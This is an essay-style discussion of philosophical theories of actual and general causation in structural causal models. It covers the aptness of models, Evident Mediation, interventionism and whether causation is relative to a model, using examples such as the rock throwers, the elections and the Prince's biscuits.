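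Blanchard and Schaffer treat the second antidote story similarly. In this story, someone adds poison to the drink only because the antidote is already in it. Even with a variable for neutralisation, the antidote still counts as a cause, but they argue that the variable shows why this verdict sounds wrong. If the neutralisation had failed, the antidote would have led to the victim's death. They suggest that the remaining fault may lie in the definition of causation and not in the model.

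Defenders of normality also point out that people can disagree about causes while apparently accepting the same causal model. In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Fischer thinks that this point, if it is about how people actually reason, is vulnerable to a version of what Fischer calls Blanchard and Schaffer's "adjust-the-model argument". People who seem to share a model may really be using different ones.

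Halpern answers that some cases still need normality, and cites Jonathan Livengood's election examples. In the heavily Republican district where neither Jack nor Jill voted, the plain HP definition treats their abstentions alike, although Jack usually votes Republican and Jill usually votes Democrat. A careful model can separate them by making each person's preference exogenous, so that only whether they vote can vary. Jack's vote could then only have helped the Republican, so his abstention isn't a cause of the Republican victory, but Jill's is. Halpern finds this solution "draconian" because it forces us to decide how strong a preference must be before we treat it as fixed, whereas a normality ordering can represent degrees of preference.

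In another of Livengood's elections, 19 people choose between Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann gets 17 votes, Ben 2 and Cara none. Under the updated definition, each vote for Ben is a cause of Ann's victory. This is because, if eight of Ann's voters had chosen Cara, making the count 9–2–8, one of Ben's voters could have forced a tie by also switching to Cara. Without Cara on the ballot, Ben's voters could only have switched to Ann, so their votes wouldn't have been causes. It seems odd that a candidate with no votes should make this difference.

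The modified definition handles this election without normality. Any change that stops Ann from winning must move at least eight of her voters, because otherwise she keeps at least 10 of the 19 votes. Moving eight to Ben is enough by itself, so by minimality no vote for Ben is part of a cause. But the modified definition doesn't help with Jack and Jill. Suppose the Republican wins by 101 votes. If 50 Republican voters had switched to the Democrat, the lead would have been one vote, and a Democratic vote from either Jack or Jill would have made it a tie. So each abstention is part of a joint cause.

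Halpern also discusses the 2000 US presidential election. Many people say that Ralph Nader caused Al Gore's defeat, but nobody says that Gore caused Nader's. If we treat the votes of most Bush and Gore supporters as fixed, Nader's voters are still a cause of Gore's defeat, but Gore's voters aren't a cause of Nader's. It is simpler to consider who entered the race. If Nader hadn't run, most of his votes would probably have gone to Gore, whereas if Gore hadn't run, another Democrat would have run and taken most of his votes. An accurate model of those alternatives gives the right answer without any ranking of what is normal.

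Blanchard and Schaffer could say that Jack's voting Democrat isn't a serious possibility. That would give the right verdict, but it would turn the judgement about what is normal for Jack into a judgement about what is possible for him. Adding the missing events removes the need for some uses of normality, as with the unneeded antidote, but others only move from the definition into the choice of which values a variable can take. Halpern proved that extra variables can always make the updated definition's stricter AC2(b) unnecessary, but he notes that no similar theorem exists for normality.

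### McDonald's test for missing variables

Blanchard and Schaffer concede that "essential structure" is vague. McDonald tries to define it without relying on our sense of what caused what. Her proposal distinguishes two kinds of intermediate variable. Suppose that W depends directly on X, and Z depends directly on W. Then W *fully mediates* between X and Z if X drops out of Z's equation once we include W, and *partially mediates* if X still appears there alongside W.

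A model can harmlessly leave out full mediators, and it must leave some out if there are always further events between a cause and its effect. McDonald argues that leaving out a partial mediator is not harmless. Her principle, Evident Mediation, requires an apt model to include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables if we added that event alone and the model stayed accurate.

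Sometimes an effect depends on a cause only when we hold something else fixed. For example, the shattering of the bottle depends on Suzy's throw if we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit. Billy's miss also depends on her throw, so a variable for whether his rock hits partially mediates between her throw and the shattering. Without that variable, we can't hold his miss fixed, and the model doesn't show this kind of dependence.

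| Model | Variable to add | New equation for the effect | Does the principle require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocks: BS = ST ∨ BT | SH (Suzy's rock hits) | BS = SH ∨ BT | No, because SH replaces ST |
| Rocks: BS = ST ∨ BT | BH (Billy's rock hits) | BS = ST ∨ BH | Yes, because ST remains |
| Antidote: VS = A ∨ B | PN (poison neutralised) | VS = A ∨ PN | Yes, because A remains |

McDonald thinks this answers Hall's original worry about structural equations, that they can't distinguish protection from mere precaution. A neighbourhood patrol causes a family to sleep peacefully if it stops a burglar, but not if no burglar comes, even though it would have stopped one. If a model of the quiet night has variables for the threat and the patrol, the principle also requires one for whether the patrol stops anyone. With that variable added, the patrol is no longer a cause of the family's sleep.

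McDonald answers the objection that the principle requires far too many variables, such as variables for whether a billiard ball is blocked, explodes or dissolves on its way to a pocket. In an ordinary game, McDonald argues, nothing is there to block the ball, so whether it is blocked doesn't depend on whether anyone strikes the cue ball. A variable for blocking therefore doesn't mediate, and the model can leave it out unless it already has a variable for the presence of an obstacle. Similarly, a model doesn't need a variable for neutralisation if nobody has added an antidote and the model has no variable for one.

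### Where the test goes wrong

The vote on corporate taxes raises a problem that McDonald doesn't discuss. The coarsest model had only the payment to Sammy (C), his yes vote (D) and the passing of the bill (E), with D = C and E = ¬C ∨ D. In this model, the payment wrongly fails to count as a cause under both the HP definition and the one McDonald takes from Hitchcock. We can get the right result by adding Tammy's vote, B = ¬C. But E's equation then becomes B ∨ D, which doesn't contain C. Tammy's vote *fully* mediates between C and E, so we can leave her vote out under Evident Mediation.

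McDonald has a partial defence. On her account, something is a cause if it is a cause in *some* apt model, and the payment is a cause in the model that includes Tammy's vote. But this defence also applies to the train. A model with a variable for the right-hand track but not the left has the same equations as the coarsest model of the vote, and in it the flip is correctly not a cause of the arrival. Adding a variable for the left-hand track makes the flip a cause. To avoid this, McDonald has to say that there could only have been one train, so the tracks can't have separate variables. The requirement of distinctness then decides the case without Evident Mediation.

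Distinctness also has to keep the principle from requiring too many variables. In the forest fire where the match and the lightning were each enough, let MatchAlone be Match ∧ ¬Lightning. The fire's equation becomes Lightning ∨ MatchAlone. Since Lightning remains in it, MatchAlone partially mediates between the lightning and the fire. If MatchAlone stood for an event, the principle would require us to include it, and the match would stop being a cause. McDonald can reply that "the match without the lightning" isn't distinct from the match and the lightning, whereas the neutralisation of a poison is a separate chemical reaction. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on an account of distinct events, and McDonald acknowledges elsewhere that philosophers haven't completed one.

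The principle might also be impossible to satisfy. McDonald considers a case in which the gravity of Billy's rock keeps Suzy's on course at every moment of its flight. Representing this fully would take infinitely many variables. She replies that we would have to add at least two variables at once, one for each rock's position, whereas the principle requires only variables that partially mediate when added one at a time. This keeps the model finite, but a model that satisfies the principle can then leave out structure that appears only when we add variables together.

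McDonald's reply doesn't work for Halpern's alternating sequence, where each new variable partially mediates by itself. X₁ depends on U, and both appear in the equation for B. Y₁ depends on X₁, and both appear there too. The same is true of every later pair. If all these variables stood for real events, no model in the sequence would be apt. She could answer that the world doesn't contain such sequences, but the principle doesn't guarantee that.

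A model may satisfy the principle without our knowing it. To find out, McDonald suggests looking for an obvious missing mediator and checking whether the model agrees with our intuitions about what caused what. She distinguishes these checks from the conditions a model must meet to satisfy the principle. Those conditions don't mention actual causes, so the definition isn't circular. But if we use our intuitions to approve the model, we can't then use the model to correct those intuitions.

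In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) describes Hall's more pessimistic conclusion that causal models can't provide a theory of causation, because they only represent situations whose causal structure we already understand. Nappo reaches a similar conclusion about theories that add normality. McDonald answers that anyone who rejects a model's verdict should have to identify the missing variable. This is the best defence of models in a real dispute, because people can often look for such a variable without agreeing on the cause. For example, lawyers who disagree about whose bullet killed someone can still agree on which side it entered from.

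### Does a stable verdict show that a model is apt?

Blanchard and Schaffer also require stability, meaning that adding variables shouldn't overturn a model's causal verdicts. Halpern and Hitchcock instead treat a settled verdict as evidence that a model has enough variables. McDonald reports that most philosophers think stability should follow from some other requirement rather than stand by itself. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models* she suspects that Evident Mediation makes a separate stability requirement unnecessary, but leaves the full discussion for later. The vote counts against this, because the models with and without Tammy's vote both satisfy Evident Mediation but give different verdicts on the payment to Sammy.

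We can state the stability requirement without knowing the right verdict, because we only need to compare verdicts across models, so a wrong verdict can also meet it. For example, Lewis's theory, confined to a model's variables, counts Chris's smoking as a cause of his survival once the model includes his cancer and chemotherapy, and adding more variables doesn't change this. The coarser model, which leaves out the cancer and chemotherapy, gave the better answer that his smoking was not a cause.

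Hall's recoded model is an even clearer example. In the original version, which omits the arrow from D to X, David's report is a but-for cause of the record for Betty. But-for causes remain causes in every conservative extension, so no such extension can change this judgement. David's report would still be a cause if we put Alice's report back into the model, with A = 1 exactly when X = D, and with B = A. The model would pass any test of stability, though it is wrong about what would have happened if David had given a different report.

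Stability is therefore better treated as evidence that a model is apt than as part of what "apt" means, and it is useful evidence only once we have checked the equations and the variables in other ways. A change of verdict is usually more informative. When adding BH changes the verdict on Billy's throw, we learn that the order in which the rocks arrived matters, and we can find out what it was. A verdict that has stayed the same with every variable we have tried may still depend on one that nobody has thought of.

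## Is causation itself relative to a model?

If a verdict changes when we add a variable, we may have learned something the first model left out. Some philosophers go further and hold that there is no fact about what caused what until we choose the variables. Philosophers have debated this view most directly for general claims, such as "salt causes heart disease".

### Bottled water and heart disease

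In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward defined causes by what an ideal experimenter could change. His definitions refer to a set of variables, V:

- X is a *direct cause* of Y relative to V if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while other interventions hold every other variable in V fixed.
- X is a *contributing cause* of Y relative to V if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while every variable in V that is off the chain stays fixed at some value.

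An intervention here is a possible event in the world, not just a change to an equation. It must take over control of X from X's other causes and affect Y only through X. It must also be independent of anything that causes Y by another route.

Woodward defines a contributing cause relative to a chosen set of variables. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that this makes causation depend on someone's perspective. Woodward replied that the definition tells us when we can correctly *represent* X as a contributing cause. X is a contributing cause without qualification if that representation is correct relative to some set of variables.

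This reply works only if adding variables never removes a cause. Strevens argued that it can remove one, and *Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) sets out his example in detail. An experimenter tests whether bottled water causes heart disease by feeding people salty food so that they drink more of it. Salt hardens the arteries, so the people who drink more water also get more heart disease. Strevens claims that if our variables are only salt, water and heart disease, the salt counts as an intervention and water therefore counts as a cause. If we add a variable for artery hardening, the model includes a route from salt to heart disease that bypasses water, so salt is no longer an intervention and water no longer counts as a cause.

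McCain answers that the salt was never an intervention. The experimenter could lock people in a room with a fixed amount of water and vary only how much salty food they eat. Heart disease would change while the water stayed the same, so salt is already a direct cause of heart disease relative to the three variables.

Strevens also gives a harder version, in which salty food sometimes leads people to drink bottled water and sometimes red wine, and the wine protects them enough to cancel the salt's overall harm. McCain replies that if we made people drink so much water that they drank no wine, more salt would again mean more heart disease.

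That is enough if a stomach full of water stops people from drinking wine. But suppose that wine lovers drink wine however much water they have had. Holding water intake fixed then leaves the overall rate of heart disease the same with or without salt. Salt still fails as an intervention, because people's tastes also help to determine who drinks water. But taste isn't one of the three variables, so this reply depends on a cause outside the set.

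Strevens anticipated such a move and said that if the conditions on interventions refer to causal facts outside V, then Woodward is defining causation without qualification in terms of itself. This is true, but Woodward never promised to define causation in non-causal terms. The circularity makes his account less ambitious, but it doesn't make causation depend on anyone's perspective.

Statham (2018), in *Woodward and variable relativity*, agrees with McCain that Strevens's objection fails, but finds a different problem. Woodward also wants to avoid saying that X causes Y in some background conditions but not in others. Statham argues that Woodward's account is too permissive unless he adds restrictions. For example, if any variable set and any fixed values are allowed, we could include a variable for a gang that terrifies people in red scarves. Wearing a red scarf would then be a cause of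 heart disease, even in places with no such gang.

### A cause that appears only in a larger set

McCain also argues more generally that if something isn't a direct cause relative to one set of variables, adding more can't make it one. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives counterexamples. We can read the simplest as a story about a drug. Let S be 1 if a patient takes the drug, W be 1 if the patient has a certain gene, and R be 1 if the patient recovers. Half of all patients have the gene.

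| | No drug | Drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery without the gene | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with the gene | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery overall | 50% | 50% |

The drug isn't a cause of recovery relative to {S, R}, because giving or withholding it leaves the recovery rate at 50%, but it is a direct cause relative to {S, W, R}.

This example needs exactly half of the patients to have the gene. In Eberhardt's main example, X affects Z directly and also through Y, and two unobserved variables, U₁ and U₂, affect Z as well. Suppose that U₁ and Y are both 1. Changing X from 0 to 1 then lowers the probability of Z from 80% to 65% if U₂ is 1, and raises it from 80% to 90% if U₂ is 0. Since U₂ is 1 in 40% of cases, the average change is

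0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × (+10) = 0 percentage points.

In all other cases, X makes no difference to Z once Y is fixed. A scientist could therefore set X, Y and Z in any combination and never detect the direct effect of X on Z. A scientist who also controlled U₁ and U₂ could detect it.

An intervention that slightly changed how Y responds to its causes, instead of completely determining Y, would also reveal the effect, even with U₁ and U₂ unobserved. Woodward's definition doesn't allow such interventions, so what counts as a cause relative to a set of variables also depends on which interventions we allow.

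We could exclude all these examples by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph requires it, not because influences happen to cancel. Exact cancellation is extremely unlikely if the probabilities are chosen at random. But Eberhardt notes that deterministic causes also violate faithfulness, so making it part of the definition would exclude them too.

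These cases don't refute Woodward's reply to Strevens, because the larger set adds a cause instead of removing one. But the reply has the awkward consequence that the drug is a cause of recovery without qualification, even though someone who knows nothing about the gene can't use the drug to change the recovery rate. For an account that links causation to control, this is a reason to keep causation relative to a variable set, as *Variable relativity of causation is good* recommends. Still, a doctor who was told that the drug has no effect on recovery would be badly misled.

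### From "a cause in this model" to "a cause"

In *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, Hall (2006) tries to remove one source of relativity for particular events. His example has the same equations as the vote on corporate taxes. Suppose we describe the vote with only the payment to Sammy (C), his yes vote (D) and the passing of the bill (E). The obvious equations, D = C and E = D, imply that the bill would have failed without the payment. The full model, which includes Tammy, implies that it would have passed. Hall holds that the first claim is simply false, and refuses to say that each claim is true relative to its own model.

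He therefore gives a recipe for writing equations, adapted from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. We take the complete physical state of the world at the time of the payment, change only what we must to remove the payment, and use the laws of nature to work out what happens next. To find the equation for a later variable, we do this for every combination of values of the earlier variables in the model, changing each variable at the time it refers to. For these three variables, the recipe gives E = 1 − C + CD, or equivalently E = ¬C ∨ D. Every model built this way gives the same answer about what would have happened without the payment.

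Models can match in this respect and still differ in what counts as a cause. Under the HP definition, the payment isn't a cause in the coarsest model of the vote, which has the equation E = ¬C ∨ D, but it is a cause in the full model.

Hall's recipe also casts doubt on the standard equations for Suzy and Billy's rocks. BH = 0 could mean that Billy's rock never gets near the bottle, or that it arrives after the bottle has shattered. The equation BS = SH ∨ BH seems true on the first reading, because a bottle that no rock comes near stays whole. But BH = BT ∧ ¬SH needs the second reading, because Suzy's hit doesn't stop Billy's rock from arriving.

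The ambiguity matters when Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and we set BH to 0. The modified HP definition relies on this setting to count Suzy's throw as a cause, and the updated definition relies on it to rule out Billy's. BH could be 0 here because something knocked Billy's rock aside, but that isn't why it was 0 in the actual story.

Even if we accept the usual equations, the coarse and detailed models of the rocks give conflicting verdicts. Under the updated definition, Billy's throw is a cause only in the coarse model. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself only in the detailed model. McDonald reports that theorists generally call something a cause if it is a cause in *some* apt model, though Hall in 2007 required it to be a cause in *every* apt model. We could also accept the verdict that adding further variables would not change. In the table, we assume that both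 models are apt and that adding variables to the detailed model would not change its verdicts.

| Rule | Billy's throw, updated definition | Suzy's throw by itself, modified definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some apt model | Cause | Cause |
| Every apt model | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The settled verdict | Not a cause | Cause |

The "some" rule is wrong about Billy because it lets one carelessly built model establish a cause, and the "every" rule is wrong about Suzy because it lets one such model rule a cause out. Both rules give the right answers if we decide that the coarse model isn't apt, so their reliability depends on our test of aptness.

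Waiting for a settled verdict gives the right answers here, but we can't always tell that a verdict has settled. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw remains a cause in every conservative extension. Billy's status under the updated definition is less secure. Suppose we discover a variable X, which is actually 1, and the equation for the shattering becomes

BS = (SH ∨ BH) ∧ (X ∨ BT)

If we set X to 0, the bottle shatters only if Billy throws, so his throw is a cause again. In Halpern's alternating sequence, the verdict never stops changing.

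### Defending the model

Halpern accepts that causation is relative to a model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), he imagines a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a crash on a sharp bend. A road engineer may focus on the bend, a politician on the law that lets 18-year-olds drink, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Each can make one factor endogenous and treat the others as background. Halpern sees this relativity as an advantage, because we look for causes partly to learn what to do differently next time, and different people can change different things.

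They need not disagree in this example, though. If one model made all these factors endogenous, each could be a but-for cause of the death. When the engineer treats the drinking as exogenous, her model leaves open whether it was a cause. The arsonist's lawyer is a harder case for Halpern, because adding only a variable for the match acting without the lightning makes the match a non-cause.

*Causes and Explanations* concedes that the choice of model is ultimately subjective, including the choice of which hypothetical settings to take seriously. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that this subjectivity makes it especially important to justify the model. In court, for example, the prosecution might present one model of the fire and the defence another. Each side could then use evidence to challenge the other's equations, or point out a variable that the other left out.

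It is less clear what the winning side has shown. If its model is better because it describes what happened between the match and the flames, then facts outside both models settle the dispute. If it is better only because it suits the court's purposes, someone with other purposes could justify the opposite verdict. Halpern's advice to include variables for the mechanism fits the first view, but his discussion of the crash fits the second.

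### Two lamps and a plate of biscuits

McDonald thinks causation is relative to a modal profile, the range of possibilities we allow for a situation. In her example, two lamps on one switch need one variable if there is only one piece of copper, but two variables if there could be a second piece. So a model can be accurate relative to one range of possibilities and inaccurate relative to another, even though the lamps are the same.

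This can affect causal verdicts, as with the two railway tracks. Suppose the switch is up, so lamp 1 is on, and we ask whether the switch's position caused the room to be lit. With a single variable for which lamp is on, the room is lit whether the switch is up or down, so its position isn't a cause. If each lamp has its own variable, we can keep lamp 2 off while moving the switch down, and the room goes dark, so the switch's position is a cause under the modified HP definition.

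McDonald argues that this is a problem for the rule that one apt model is enough. In an example from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant. He eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. McDonald adds that the greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:20, that the palace puts out biscuits only then, and that it takes at least twenty minutes to run from one place to the other.

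If we hold these facts fixed, the Prince can either eat biscuits or water the plant, but not both. A variable with those two values represents his options accurately, and it makes his eating biscuits a but-for cause of the plant's death. If one apt model is enough for causation, his eating biscuits is a cause without qualification. This seems wrong, because he could have done both in a more convenient palace.

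McDonald proposes that causation itself holds relative to a range of possibilities. The Prince's eating the biscuits caused the plant's death given the timetable and layout of the palace, but not given that he could have both eaten the biscuits and watered the plant. The unqualified claim sounds wrong because it doesn't mention the range. McDonald expects that people usually prefer ranges that hold fixed only facts common in everyday life, since a causal claim that depends on a palace's timetable is of little use elsewhere.

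McDonald describes her view as realism without objectivity. Once we choose a range of possibilities, what caused what isn't up to us, but no range is uniquely correct. She admits this is a disadvantage for anyone who thinks there must be a single answer. The view also makes some disagreements hard to understand. If the Queen blames the biscuits and her gardener doesn't, both could be right, because they may have different possibilities in mind.

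### Starting with a small model

In *Reply to Jim Woodward's Comments on Wolfgang Spohn's Laws of Belief*, Spohn (2019) treats causation within a model as the starting point for understanding causation in general. On his definition, A is a direct cause of B if both happened, A came first, and A is positively relevant to B given everything else that happened before B and that the model has variables for.

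A small model can therefore contain false causes. In a model of only Suppes's falling barometer and the storm, for example, the barometer is a direct cause of the storm until we add the earlier air pressure. On Woodward's definition, the barometer isn't a cause even relative to this small model, because forcing the needle down wouldn't cause a storm. Spohn points out that Woodward can get this result only by referring to things outside the model, since an intervention must be independent of every other cause of the storm, including those the model omits.

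Lewis avoided relying on models by talking about whole possible worlds. Spohn complains that this approach has produced few theorems, because proving anything in detail requires describing the worlds with particular variables, which brings us back to models.

Spohn instead studies how causal judgements in larger models relate to those in smaller ones. He proves that, given faithfulness, if Y causally depends on X in a small model, then in a larger one either Y still depends on X or the two have a common cause. For example, the barometer and the storm have a common cause, the air pressure. Spohn suggests thinking of absolute causation as causation relative to a universal model that contains every variable. He calls this model "absolutely fictitious and ill defined", but thinks that the way larger models correct smaller ones indicates how the universal model would correct ours.

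This is a more careful version of waiting for the verdict to settle, and it has a similar weakness. Spohn has proved such theorems only for variables, not for particular events, and Halpern's sequence shows that under the updated HP definition, verdicts on events may never settle. Spohn also admits that his approach doesn't make it easier to find out what causes what.

### Does relativity make causation a matter of opinion?

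On Spohn's account, causation is at first relative to a person's beliefs as well as to a model. A is positively relevant to B if becoming more confident in A would make that person more confident in B, and Spohn thinks no other notion of relevance works. Two people who use the same variables but have different beliefs can therefore reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Spohn then tries to get from this relative notion of causation to an objective one.

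McDonald's view doesn't make causation depend on opinion in this way. We choose whether to consider a second piece of copper, but the wiring then determines whether moving the switch would make the room go dark, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, speed isn't subjective even though a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the track.

Adding normality to the HP definition lets causal judgements depend on opinion again, because people who accept the same equations can disagree about what is normal. How much they depend on opinion varies with the meaning of "normal", since how often people poison coffee is a matter of fact but what we should expect of them may not be.

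Models can also conflict because someone is missing a fact. Two people may both want to know whether Billy's throw broke the bottle, though one uses the coarse model of the rocks and the other uses the detailed one. The person with the coarse model has left out the order in which the rocks arrived, and would probably change their mind on learning it. The road engineer, however, has no reason to withdraw her claim about the bend when she learns that the driver was drunk.

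People can also disagree about which question to ask. Suppose the Prince wants us to hold fixed that he was never going to water the plant. Within that range of possibilities, his failure to water it made no difference. But the Queen could reply that she wants to know what would have happened if he had done as he agreed.
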